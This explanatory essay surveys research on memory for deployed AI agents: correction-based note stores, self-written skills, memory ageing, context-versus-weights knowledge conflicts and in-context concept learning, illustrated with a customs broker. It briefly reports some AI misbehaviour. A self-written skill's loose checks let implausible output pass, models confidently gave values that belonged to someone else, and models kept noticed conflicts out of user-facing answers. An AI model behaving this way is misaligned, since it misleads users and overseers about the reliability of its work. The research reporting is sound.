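When a conversation ended, the harness prompted the model to write a rule, "when the customer does this, then do that", and a question that a future agent might ask, which the search would use to find the rule. If the verdict agent had failed, it could record only what to avoid, because it didn't have the right answer. If the corrections agent had failed, its rule had to copy details such as product names and amounts exactly, and the software rejected rules that left any out. In later conversations, the agent got one reminder at the start and then decided when to search the store.

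The table includes an experiment in which each model read the other's notes, which I come to below.

| Agent | Success rate over all attempts | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, baseline | 6.4% | 13 |
| Mistral Large, verdicts | 10.3% | 16 |
| Mistral Large, corrections | 17.0% | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, baseline | 24.8% | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, corrections | 39.7% | 62 |
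| Mistral Large, reading Sonnet's notes | 28.9% | 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, reading Mistral's notes | 31.4% | 46 |

Mistral Large, a model that organisations can run on their own computers, solved on average 1.6 times as many tasks as its baseline with verdicts and 2.6 times as many with corrections. These averages include the first attempt, when the store held little or nothing useful. On that attempt, the baseline agent solved 6 tasks, the verdict agent 5 and the corrections agent 9. By the fourth attempt, the verdict agent solved 14 and the corrections agent 23, while the baseline stayed about the same.

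Of the 84 tasks that the baseline never solved, the agent solved 22 at least once with corrections and 5 with verdicts. The gap is unsurprising, since a bare verdict can only help the agent keep a solution it has already found. With corrections, Claude Sonnet 5, a much stronger model, solved 26 tasks on its first attempt and 48 on its fourth. Tablan and colleagues did not test verdicts with Sonnet because of the cost, so the evidence on verdicts, the feedback a business is most likely to have, comes only from the weaker model.

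The benchmark's own reliability measure hides these gains. It estimates how likely it is that $k$ of the four attempts, picked at random, all succeeded. A task with $c$ successes contributes

$$\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{4}{k}}$$

If the agent fails once, reads its note and then succeeds three times, the task contributes 0.75 for $k=1$, 0.5 for $k=2$, 0.25 for $k=3$ and nothing for $k=4$. All three Mistral agents therefore score 3.1% at $k=4$. Tablan and colleagues prefer to measure how often a success was followed by another success on the next attempt. For Mistral this was 88% with verdicts and 65% with corrections. But the baseline reached 61% with no memory, because its few successes were mostly on tasks it could solve reliably, so the 65% is weak evidence that the notes helped the agent repeat its successes. Sonnet's gain was clearer, from 70% without corrections to 83% with them.

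### Lessons or stored answers?

The same tasks came up four times, so the store may simply have held the answers. Tablan and colleagues argue against this because the customer's hidden instructions never reach the store, and the simulated customer behaves a little differently each time, so the agent has to recognise the situation before a rule can help. They also point out that the notes helped a different model. This second argument seems weak to me, because that model was working on the same 97 tasks, and stored answers would help any model with those.

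The order of the attempts gives better evidence. When the agent first attempted the last tasks, its store was already full of lessons from the others. If those lessons carried over, first attempts should have gone clearly better than the baseline's. Mistral solved 9 tasks against the baseline's 6, and Sonnet solved 26 against 22, which the researchers treat as parity. They suggest that each task in this benchmark depends on its own rule. The experiment shows that an agent can stop repeating a particular mistake once someone has given it the right actions, but leaves open whether the agent gets better at banking in general. Avoiding repeated mistakes would still be valuable to a broker whose importers keep asking the same things.

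The feedback was also better than most businesses could expect. The evaluator was never wrong and replied as soon as the conversation ended, whereas a customs broker may learn of an error from an audit two years later, or never. Tablan and colleagues did not test noisy feedback, and they ran each version only once. They also sell the memory system they tested, but they have released the data and test software so others can check the results.

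Notes could also make an agent worse at tasks it already handles. Of the 13 tasks that Mistral's baseline solved at least once, the verdict agent solved 11 and the corrections agent 10, but losses that small could be due to chance.

### Do self-written skills help?

Good skills written by people clearly help. Li and colleagues tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks, and human-written skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Three of these combinations also tried the tasks with skills that the agents had written themselves, and all three did worse than with no skills:

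| Model | No skills | Self-written skills | Human-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The average loss was only 1.3 points in an earlier edition of the benchmark, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills. The size of the loss matters less than how the agents wrote the skills. In the current edition, their instructions told them to write skills for the task without solving it, so they had no experience to draw on. The benchmark therefore tested whether a model can write a useful manual from what it already knows.

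Li and colleagues read some of the runs to find out what went wrong. In 10 of 12 runs by GPT-5.5 and Gemini, the agent that had to solve the task never opened the skills, so the skills' content doesn't explain why those two models lost 11 points. In other runs the agent followed a bad skill. On a task about measuring vital signs by radar, the self-written script's checks were so loose that its own implausible output passed.

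Zhong and colleagues had agents learn skills from practice on one example of a task, then tested those skills on all the task's variants. There were 20 tasks with 100 variants in total, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted them in every condition. It passed 10.2% of the time without skills, 74.5% with human-written skills, and between 27% and 31% on average with skills from four automatic methods. The comparison favors the human-written skills because the researchers kept only tasks that the agent struggled with alone and could solve with those skills.

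They also extended two of the methods to four rounds of revision on office tasks such as scheduling and form-filling. When the agent reviewed only its own work, accuracy rose after the first revision and then fell sharply. When it could ask a teacher with access to the human-written skill, accuracy rose steadily. This fits the banking result, where corrections helped far more than verdicts. But in the main comparison, which had fewer rounds and six models writing skills, accuracy was slightly lower with teacher feedback than with self-review (27.5% against 31.1%), so the benefit of a teacher is not well established.

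A deployed agent rarely meets exactly the same task again. In *ContinualSkillBench*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 100 different tasks in each of five fields, including law, finance and healthcare. The tasks got harder and drew on overlapping abilities. After each one, the agent received feedback and could write or revise skills. Agents that worked through the sequence scored higher than agents that started each task afresh in 14 of 15 combinations of model and field. Experience from one task can therefore help with another, at least when the tasks are related.

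Guan and colleagues then took away the skill library but kept the earlier conversations and feedback in the context. Over two models and three fields, the average scores were:

| Condition | Average score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Every task afresh | 0.469 |
| Earlier conversations and feedback | 0.585 |
| Earlier conversations, feedback and self-written skills | 0.582 |

Having the agent write skills added nothing on average to what it gained from its own history. Skills helped on tasks that demanded an exact answer or a fixed procedure, but the agent usually did better without them on open-ended work, perhaps because a written procedure tied it too closely to earlier solutions. Some of the gain from history may come from learning what form of answer the evaluator accepts. GPT-5.3-Codex went from 32% to 86% on healthcare questions with one exact answer, and it seems unlikely to have learned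 that much medicine from a few dozen tasks. However, a deployed agent's history will eventually outgrow its context, and then it will need notes of some kind.

More recent systems do better, according to their developers. In *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026), agents did better with self-written skills than with none, but worse than with human-written ones. *Skill∞* (2026) reports a pass rate of 60.7% on 83 SkillsBench tasks with automatically optimised skills, against 56.4% with human-written ones and 45.5% with none. The optimised skills gained most of their lead in software, media and mathematics (92% against 40%, but on only five tasks), and did worse than the human-written ones in cybersecurity, science and finance. No independent group appears to have repeated either result.

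### Can one model use another's notes?

Notes written by one model can help another, so a broker may not have to start again with every new model. Tablan and colleagues had Mistral and Sonnet each build a store of notes from corrections, then froze the stores and let each model read the other's. Mistral's success rate rose from 6.4% to 28.9% with Sonnet's notes, and Sonnet's rose from 24.8% to 31.4% with Mistral's.

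Sonnet gained less mainly because Mistral had solved only 7 of the tasks that Sonnet never solved alone, while Sonnet had solved 49 of the tasks that Mistral never solved alone. On both sets of tasks, the model reading the other's notes succeeded in about 31% of its attempts. Mistral did better with Sonnet's notes than with its own (17.0%), partly because its own store started out empty. On its fourth attempt with its own notes, it reached 24%.

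Tablan and colleagues cite a contrary finding from *MemCollab* (2026), that giving one model's memory to another could make the second model perform worse than it did with no memory. *MemCollab* attributes this to notes containing the first model's habits and shortcuts as well as knowledge of the task. The two findings may be compatible, because the banking notes came from stores built on corrections. In those stores, the rules written after failures copied the right actions word for word, which left little room for a model's habits. Tablan and colleagues didn't test whether notes from verdicts alone would transfer as well.

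Skills that models write with less help can transfer too. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, Sonnet 4.6 passed 38.5% of the time with the best set of skills from Gemini 3 Flash, a model from another company, and 38.8% with its own best set.

### How stores age

All these experiments are short compared with the life of a deployed agent. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, simulated 50 conversation sessions totaling about 122,000 tokens and asked questions about them at intervals. They compared ten memory systems, each with several small models. The table shows six of the systems with Claude Haiku 5.5, which both maintained the memory and answered the questions.

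| Memory system | Facts missing from the store by session 50 | Fall in accuracy on facts still in the store | Changed values for which the agent gave another version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search over the raw conversations | 0% | 29 points | 56% |
| MemoryOS | 0% | 22 points | 81% |
| Summary | 60% | 24 points | 35% |
| Consolidated notes | 88% | 23 points | 13% |
| Notes the model manages itself | 1% | 3 points | 4% |
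| SimpleMem | 0% | 4 points | 6% |

The middle column measures interference, the drop in accuracy as similar entries build up. The facts it covers were all still in the store and had never changed, but a growing number of near-matches kept the right entries out of the search results. In the customs store, the near-matches would be hundreds of notes about other importers' helmets. The agent rarely admitted that it didn't know and increasingly gave a value that belonged to someone else. However, the instructions asked only for a value, which discouraged it from declining.

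The last column covers revisions. Systems that keep every version of a value often answered with an old one, as with the broker's 5% notice. Memory that the model keeps rewriting had fewer old values but lost facts that had never changed. Questions about a value's history, such as how many times it had changed, were harder still, and even a model with the whole history in its context struggled with them. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a system should work out these answers when it writes to the store. Conclusions that rest on a changed fact could also become outdated. If the customs agent noted in spring that supplier A was the cheapest, a later record of the 8% duty would not update that note.

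Zhu and colleagues stress that no system is best on every measure, but the last two systems in the table lost very little on any of them. The model matters a great deal. When the model managed its own notes, they had lost 76% of the facts by session 50 with GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, compared with 1% with Haiku 5.5. Better models may therefore largely solve ageing at this scale when they write the notes themselves. Ageing improved much less with plain search, where the model only reads what the search returns.

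Tests that ask direct questions probably overstate how well memory works in use. In one study, accuracy fell across the tested systems when the test instead used tasks that depended on a remembered value, such as emailing "my gym". Most of the wrong replies looked complete, and only a minority asked the user for the missing detail.

A change of model can also damage the store. When Haiku 5.5 took over the consolidated notes from the older Haiku 4.5 at session 30, the share of early facts left in the store ended up 64 percentage points lower than it would have been under the old model. The newer model rewrote the notes in its own way and dropped more facts. Systems that search stored items lost almost nothing in a similar swap, because the new model didn't need to rewrite the existing items. A broker who keeps the original event records could at least have the new model rewrite its notes from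 those records.

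## When the store and the weights disagree, which does the model follow?

Suppose the store is in good order and the search works, so the 8% notice on bicycle helmets is in the context when the importer asks about her shipment. The weights still favour 5%. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict. The customs agent should follow the notice, but not an email in which a clerk typed 80% by mistake. Both reach the model as text that contradicts its training.

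### From swapped names to ClashEval

Early experiments seemed to contradict each other. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021) replaced every mention of a question's answer in a passage with another name. Models ignored the altered passages about 47% of the time, according to Jeripity Venkata (2026) in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*. A later study used fluent passages written to support a wrong answer, and models followed those about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to coherence, because a passage with swapped names still contains other details that fit the original answer.

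In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested 31 models with downloadable weights. When they replaced a one-sentence contradiction with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens, the probability of the answer stated in the context rose in every model, by a median of 19 points.

A model that ignores everything it reads would do well on a test of only false passages. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) therefore looked at both kinds of error, accepting a false passage and ignoring a correct one. They asked six models 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and recent news, first with no document and then with one that contained an answer. In some documents they altered the answer, for example by multiplying a dose by a factor between 0.1 and 10.

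| Model | Followed a wrong document although its own answer was right | Followed a right document when its own answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40% | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49% | 86% |
| Llama-3 | 53% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 84% |

These models, all from 2024 or earlier, readily accepted both correct and incorrect information from documents. They were less likely to accept a value the further it was from their own answer. For example, GPT-4o put the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation at 20 mg, while the reference value was 30 mg. It accepted 45 mg from an altered document but kept to 20 mg when the altered value was 300 mg. Models also resisted more when they had given their own answer with high probability.

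A plausibility check would keep the customs agent from using the clerk's mistaken 80% duty. But governments sometimes raise a duty from 5% to 50%, and a correct notice of such a change would also look like an error.

### What the models of 2025 and 2026 do

Jeripity Venkata asked five newer models 450 questions, such as who directed a given film, and put a sentence containing a wrong answer before each question. In another version, the model had given its own answer earlier in the conversation. For 100 of the questions, the instructions told the model to use its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model followed the false sentence.

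| Model | Sentence alone | After the model had answered | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

When instructed to use only the document, all five models followed it every time. Instructions had a larger effect than any other factor in the study.

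After they had answered, the models held on to well-known facts more than to obscure ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched on 95% of the questions about little-viewed Wikipedia subjects and on 72% of those about the most viewed. Jeripity Venkata fitted this with

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=a+\beta\,\log(V+1)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model follows the document and $V$ is the number of monthly page views. $\beta$ came out between −0.38 and −0.50, which means that each rise of one in the logarithm cuts the odds of following by 31–40%. The duty on bicycle helmets is obscure, so the notice should usually win. It might win less often if the agent has already told the importer €2,000 before it searches, which is another reason to search first.

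This preprint is by a single researcher, and all its test sentences were false. The results show that models follow a lone statement, but not that they can tell when they should.

*Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) used whole passages and found instructions less effective. When GPT-5.2 had to answer from its own knowledge, its accuracy was 89.2% with a passage supporting the right answer, 71.8% with an implausible contradiction, and 33.7% with a plausible one. When it instead had to rely on the passage alone, it scored about 31 points lower on implausible contradictions than on passages that matched its own knowledge. A single false sentence is probably easier to ignore than a plausible passage, which may be why GPT-5.5 did so well in Jeripity Venkata's test.

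None of these tests checked whether the user found out about the conflict. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, examined this with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open models. They chose 86 questions in health, psychology and economics that every model reliably answered correctly, and had a language model write a document supporting the most plausible wrong answer to each. In multiple-choice tests, the models mostly adopted the document's answer, though GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 resisted more than the others. Only about a third of responses mentioned a conflict. Gemini and the two open models often noted it in their reasoning but left it out of the answer the user would read.

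Luo and colleagues also gave the models realistic tasks, such as drafting a leaflet from the document. The models flagged false claims less often as the claims became more plausible, from nearly always to about 25% of the time. Users are also less likely to notice plausible errors themselves.

It is hard to say whether newer models follow the context more or less than older ones. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) reports results on FaithEval, a test that uses deliberately absurd passages. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave answers faithful to the passage 57.1% of the time, the stronger GPT-4 Turbo 41.2%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 73.9%. Fouilhé and colleagues found that larger models tend to rely more on their weights. But the training that turns a raw model into an assistant lowered this reliance by 13 points in the Qwen3 family and raised it by 21 in the Ministral-3 Instruct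 models. Phrasing had an even larger effect in one Qwen3 model, where the share of memorised answers differed by 95 points between an ordinary question and a prompt that began "Of course, the capital of". A single percentage for how often a model follows its context is therefore not very informative.

### Sources and repetition

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested whether 13 open models trust some sources more than others. The models saw two tables that disagreed about one detail, each attributed to a made-up source. The tables described invented people, buildings and companies, so the weights contained no answer. Models generally preferred government sources to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals.

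Repetition reversed this order. All 13 models preferred a social media account's table to the government's when the account's table appeared twice. When Schuster and colleagues instead listed two agreeing accounts above a single table, the models still preferred the government's. They responded mainly to repeated text and hardly at all to the number of independent sources. Telling them to ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order.

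Business files often repeat information, so one official notice of the 8% rate could be outnumbered by a dozen emails that copied the 5% from each other. In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022), with a quarter of the passages altered, an older question-answering system gave the original answer 67% of the time and the altered one 10%. With three quarters altered, the figures were 22% and 49%. Order can matter too. *Lost-in-the-Later* (2025) found that models often made better use of correct statements early in the context than of corrections that came later, and a file in date order puts the corrections last.

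Models can also identify the better source without relying on it much more. In *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), three Qwen models identified the source with the better record 99–100% of the time, but swapping the two sources' records changed the models' final choices by at most 4 points.

According to *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), models are also harder to persuade about facts that change or are in dispute, and these traits predict resistance better than popularity does. Jeripity Venkata found that popularity mattered more, but on stable facts such as film directors. Changing facts are the main reason to have a store, so the model may resist the broker's notices most where they are most needed.

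### Copying and recall inside the network

In each layer of a language model, attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, and other components add associations learned in training. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) scored how much each head contributed to the memorised answer and to the answer in the context. It called the top 5% on the first score "memory heads" and the top 5% on the second "context heads", and placed the conflict where the two groups' outputs meet.

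Whether an attention head pushes the model toward the context or toward its weights can depend on the input. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) switched off single heads in the small model Gemma-2b while it answered questions about capital cities. They identified the four heads whose removal most raised the probability of the context's answer when the contradiction was one sentence long. When the contradiction was a coherent passage, removing two of those same heads lowered that probability, by 13 and 17 percentage points. Removing more heads at once did not always help more. Against a coherent false passage, removing three heads raised the probability of the true capital from 0.03 to 0.24, but removing ten raised it only to 0.14.

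Li, Chen and Tong got better results by running the model twice. The first run records the outputs of a few attention heads that help consistently, and the second adds scaled copies of those outputs back in. This could push six small models towards either the context or their weights. Even when the passages were coherent but false, it almost completely reversed the models' preference for the context.

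Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, changed the vectors inside three small models directly:

$$\tilde h = h + \alpha\,(\mu_{\text{irrelevant}}-\mu_{\text{relevant}})$$

Here $h$ is the model's internal vector at a token, and the two $\mu$ are its averages over many relevant and irrelevant contexts. A relevant context asserts a wrong answer to the question, and an irrelevant one contains the same wrong answer in an unrelated sentence. A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards recall. With $\alpha=30$, Gemma2-2B gave the true answer to as many as 66% of questions, compared with almost none before. Pushing the model towards copying needed only $\alpha=-3$ and worked at several places in the input, whereas pushing it towards recall worked only at the tokens of the wrong answer and made its text less fluent.

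Farahani and colleagues conclude that copying is easier to trigger than recall. However, they prompted the models to copy the answer from the context if it was there, which may have contributed to the difference. All these interventions also need access to the model's internals, which a broker who rents a model through an API does not have.

### What a changed duty changes

A new rate also changes answers that the notice doesn't mention, and the agent has to work these out from one record. Suppose supplier A charges €40,000 for the helmets, while supplier B charges €42,400 but is in a country with a duty-free agreement. At 5%, A's helmets cost €42,000 with duty and are cheaper. At 8% they cost €43,200, so the agent should now recommend B. If some exemption covers only goods with a duty of 5% or less, the helmets no longer qualify for it.

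Researchers first tested the consequences of a changed fact by editing facts in the weights. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) uses the example of the citizenship of the author of *Misery*. If an edit replaces Stephen King with a British author, the answer should change from American to British. Such questions form a chain, in which the answer to each step is the subject of the next. In *MQuAKE* (2023), models recalled the edited facts almost perfectly under most editing methods, but their performance dropped sharply on chained questions. It improved substantially when the model wrote out the steps and got worse as the number of edits grew. The problem persists for weight edits. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports a 9.4% improvement over the best earlier method on 200 questions of two to four steps. Its measure is lenient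 because it only checks whether the new answer has become more probable than the old one.

An external store should help with multi-step reasoning because the model can read the new fact and work from it, but the model has to find the right record at every step. *Avoiding Knowledge Edit Skipping in Multi-hop Question Answering with Guided Decomposition* (2025) addresses systems that miss one. When that happens, the model uses the old fact from its weights and reasons correctly from that outdated fact in the remaining steps.

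Even with every record in the context, a model can drift back to what it learned in training. The risk is low when the model only has to write up the data it is given. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) found that models were only very slightly less faithful to false data than to true data. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) asked questions about database tables with altered values. Models could usually read a single changed cell, but they did much worse than on the original data when they had to combine tables or reason over several steps. In many of the failures, the models' explanations started using real-world knowledge instead of the table. The gap was smaller for stronger models but did not disappear. For duty calculations, the broker could avoid much of this problem with a script that reads the rate from the record and computes the total.

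A model that grades the agent's work can also bring back the old rate. Sun and colleagues compared GPT-4o's grading of 50 answers with people's. Agreement between GPT-4o and a person was 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.90 between two people. Some of the disagreements came from answers that matched the passage but contradicted what GPT-4o had learned. A grader with outdated weights could therefore mark the correct rate, €3,200, as a mistake, and the agent might then save a lesson against using it.

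### How much should the agent trust its store?

If the agent always follows its store, any false record can mislead it, whether someone planted the record or just mistyped it. If it always follows its weights, nobody can update it without retraining. What it should do depends on how often the fact changes and how often the source is wrong. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that there is a 90% chance that the duty is still 5% and a 1% chance that it is now exactly 8%. The official store contains an 8% record 99% of the time if the rate is 8%, and 0.1% of the time, by error, if it is still 5%. Leaving other rates aside, the probability that the record is right is

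$$\frac{0.01\times0.99}{0.01\times0.99+0.90\times0.001}\approx 0.92$$

So the agent should believe the notice, although it was initially 90 times more confident in 5% than in 8%. If the source were a forum with a 1-in-20 chance of wrongly reporting 8%, the same calculation would give 8% a probability of about 0.18, and the agent should look for confirmation. The evidence on repetition and on source records suggests that models don't weigh documents this way without help.

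Wu and colleagues improved accuracy by using the probabilities that the model assigned to its answers. This makes sense where a low probability signals ignorance, but an outdated model can still answer 5% with high probability. Schuster and colleagues fine-tuned a small Gemma model to respond to repeated tables as if they appeared once. Together with a prompt about credibility, this cut the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% and kept at least 72.5% of the model's original preferences between sources. An operator could do the fine-tuning once before freezing the weights, though the researchers don't know whether it would work outside their artificial setting. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) doesn't change the weights. It groups records that share a source before the model reads them, so that a dozen copied emails need not count as a dozen pieces of evidence,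 but the broker would have to know which emails were copies.

Models that reason before they answer may resist misleading documents more reliably than others, as they did in *IRB* (2026). But retrieved text still made models more likely to try to answer questions that rest on a false assumption, even when they could spot the false assumption without that text. For example, an importer who asks how to claim a helmet rebate that doesn't exist might get instructions because the search returned text about rebates.

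Where an authoritative source exists, the agent can check it instead of weighing documents against each other. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, the stronger systems returned to near-perfect accuracy once a trusted check settled the disputed fact. For duties, the agent could query the government's current tariff before it quotes a rate. For other facts, it may have to tell the importer that the sources disagree and give her both figures with their sources. Luo and colleagues tested their models without a system prompt, so it is unclear how much a standing instruction to report conflicts would raise the low rate at which models do so.

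## Can a frozen model learn a genuinely new concept from what it reads?

The customs agent can use the 8% rate as soon as it reads it, because it already knows what a duty, a percentage and a helmet are. If the government replaced percentage duties with a scheme nobody had thought of when the developer trained the model, the agent would have to learn more than a number. The more the scheme differed from what the weights already contain, the more the agent would have to learn.

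### A fact, a combination or a concept

The 8% rate is a new fact stated in terms the model already knows. An agent that has learned it gives the right amount however the importer phrases her question, and works out that supplier B is now cheaper.

Suppose the government charges duty according to a product's "return share", a term invented for the new law. The return share is the fraction of the product's material that goes back to a factory within ten years of sale, and the duty rate is 12% multiplied by one minus that fraction. For a €40,000 shipment of helmets with a return share of a quarter, the importer pays 40,000 × 0.12 × 0.75 = €3,600 in duty. The term appears nowhere in the training text, but its definition uses only fractions, materials and years, so the agent has to learn a new combination of known concepts. Correctly answering a question the law doesn't mention would be better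 evidence that it has done so than reciting the definition. For example, if the supplier starts gluing the foam liner to the shell so that neither can be recycled, the agent should see that the return share will fall and that the duty could rise to as much as €4,800.

Concepts that the model's existing representations can't express are harder to give examples of, because any definition in English turns them into combinations of things the model knows. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that people can't learn such concepts either, because they would have to form a hypothesis about what the concept means, and the hypothesis would already have to contain it. Many philosophers and psychologists reject his argument for people, whose brains change as they learn. The argument is harder to dismiss for a frozen model, whose later layers can only respond to patterns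 they learned in training.

The best candidates for genuinely new concepts are those that nobody has put into words. For example, customs officers might sort some goods by a practice that has developed over thousands of rulings. If an agent read the rulings and could then classify unfamiliar goods as the officers would, recognise which cases are borderline, and use the category in other reasoning without being prompted, it would have something close to the officers' concept. But the practice might still be an unwritten combination of known concepts, so the agent's performance alone can't prove that the model has gone beyond the concepts it started with.

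### What unlimited memory makes possible

In principle, frozen weights do not limit what an agent can compute if it has an external store. A model with a bounded context and no store that always gives its most probable output has a finite number of possible states, so it cannot do some tasks, such as checking whether the brackets match in texts of arbitrary length. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) showed that a store the model can read and write removes this limit.

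The proof uses a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer with a tape of cells that each hold a symbol, a current state, and a table of rules. At each step it reads one cell and looks up in the table what to write there, which way to move and which state to enter next. A universal Turing machine can run any program written on its tape. The one Schuurmans chose has 15 states and 2 symbols, so its table has at most 30 rules. The external memory held the tape, and Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google model with 540 billion weights, only had to apply the right rule at each step. It applied every rule correctly with a fixed set of prompts, so the model and memory together could run any program. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024), Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini did something similar with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, using the model's own growing output as the tape.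 It applied all 2,027 rules of their construction with a single system prompt.

This rules out the argument that some skills must be unlearnable because the weights are fixed. But in Schuurmans's set-up, the model does a job that a 30-line table could do, and the skill comes from the program on the tape, which somebody has to write. The theorem guarantees that some content of the store would make the customs agent calculate duties correctly under any scheme that a computer can handle, but not that the agent will write that content into its store after reading forty pages of legislation.

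Reliability is another problem, because a machine this small needs very many steps for even simple arithmetic, and a single wrong step can ruin the result. If a model got each step right with probability 0.9999, it would complete 10,000 steps without an error only about 37% of the time. So the useful evidence has to come from tests in which models read something new and then try to use it.

### Learning from a new rulebook

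Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built the largest such test, CL-bench, at Tencent and Fudan University. Experts wrote 500 contexts, which average about 10,000 tokens, and 1,899 tasks that depend on them. Some contexts are invented, such as the legal system of a fictional country or a new programming language. Others alter real material, for example by changing a scientific definition, or draw on obscure and very recent sources. When the researchers withheld the contexts, the model they tested solved fewer than 1% of the tasks, so its weights alone were almost never enough. Every context contains all the information its tasks require, so the model doesn't need to search for it.

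The table shows five of the ten models, all from 2025 and all with their reasoning modes switched on.

| Model | All tasks | Use new domain knowledge | Apply a new rule system | Follow a new procedure | Work from data or a simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 23.7% | 25.3% | 23.7% | 23.8% | 18.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.1% | 23.7% | 19.0% | 22.6% | 15.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.1% | 18.6% | 17.2% | 21.4% | 11.7% |
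| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.8% | 15.5% | 17.7% | 16.4% | 10.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.2% | 13.6% | 13.8% | 14.2% | 8.0% |

The scoring behind these low rates is very strict. According to Epoch AI's *CL-bench* page, a task counts as solved only if the answer meets all of its criteria, which average 16.6 per task and include some about completeness or format. A model that met each criterion independently with probability 0.92 would solve about a quarter of such tasks. A score of 23.7% is therefore compatible with a model that meets most criteria but misses at least one on most tasks. One mistake on a customs declaration, however, may be enough to have the shipment held.

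The errors are mostly in content rather than formatting. Dou and colleagues found that 55% of GPT-5.1's failed answers ignored something in the context, 62% misapplied something, and 35% broke a formatting rule, with many doing more than one of these. Stronger models ignored the context less often, but all ten models had misapplication rates between 60% and 66%. For example, when given documentation for the software of a delivery drone fleet, Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused a user's request to call a function that didn't exist, but then wrote an alternative that left out the mandatory airspace check and the drone's number.

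Results varied widely with the kind of novelty a task involved. Models did best on legal and regulatory rulebooks, where every model solved more than 29% of the tasks and GPT-5.1 solved more than 40%. Applying a new rulebook is close to what the customs agent would do with the return-share law. Models did much worse on new mathematical formalisms, where most solved fewer than 15% of the tasks. Raising GPT-5.1's reasoning effort from low to high improved its score only slightly, from 21.2% to 23.7%.

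Dou and colleagues conclude that models are worse at inducing a law from data than at applying a stated one, but the evidence is mixed. Every model scored lowest in the table's last column, which combines several kinds of task. On experimental data alone, GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 26.9%, better than either did overall. Tasks using observational records and simulated environments lowered the average. The contexts in that column were also the longest, averaging about 17,000 tokens against 8,000 to 12,000 elsewhere, and all models did worse as the input grew.

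According to the CL-bench paper, the knowledge in the benchmark is new, but the model supplies the reasoning. An invented legal system, for example, still uses familiar concepts such as courts, precedents and penalties. The benchmark therefore tests whether models can learn new facts and new combinations of familiar concepts from a text. Models from 2025 could do this, but not reliably. Stronger models released since then may well have higher success rates.

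A model can close some of the gap without any change to its weights. In *From Context to Skills* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a model studies a context before anyone asks about it. One copy of the model writes test questions on the context, a second tries to answer them, and a third marks the answers. Further copies look at the failures, work out what the second copy missed, and record it in notes as rules and procedures for next time. The questions get harder as the answers improve. Over time they become so extreme that the notes fill with advice for bizarre cases, so at the end the system picks the version of the notes that did best on a mixture of easy and hard questions. With these notes added, GPT-5.1 solved 25.8% of CL-bench tasks instead of 21.1%, and GPT-4.1 solved 16.5% instead of 11.1%. These gains are modest, but the system needed no outside feedback, whereas the banking agent's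 notes depended on it.

### Explanations or examples?

*A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could learn to translate Kalamang from a grammar book and examples. Kalamang is a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. The benchmark scored translations from 0 to 100 by how many short strings of characters they shared with a correct translation. The best model reached 44.7 from Kalamang into English and 45.8 from English into Kalamang, while a person who had learned from the same materials reached 51.6 and 57.0. According to Google's *Gemini 1.5* report (2024), a model with room for the whole book in its context translated into Kalamang about as well as the human learner.

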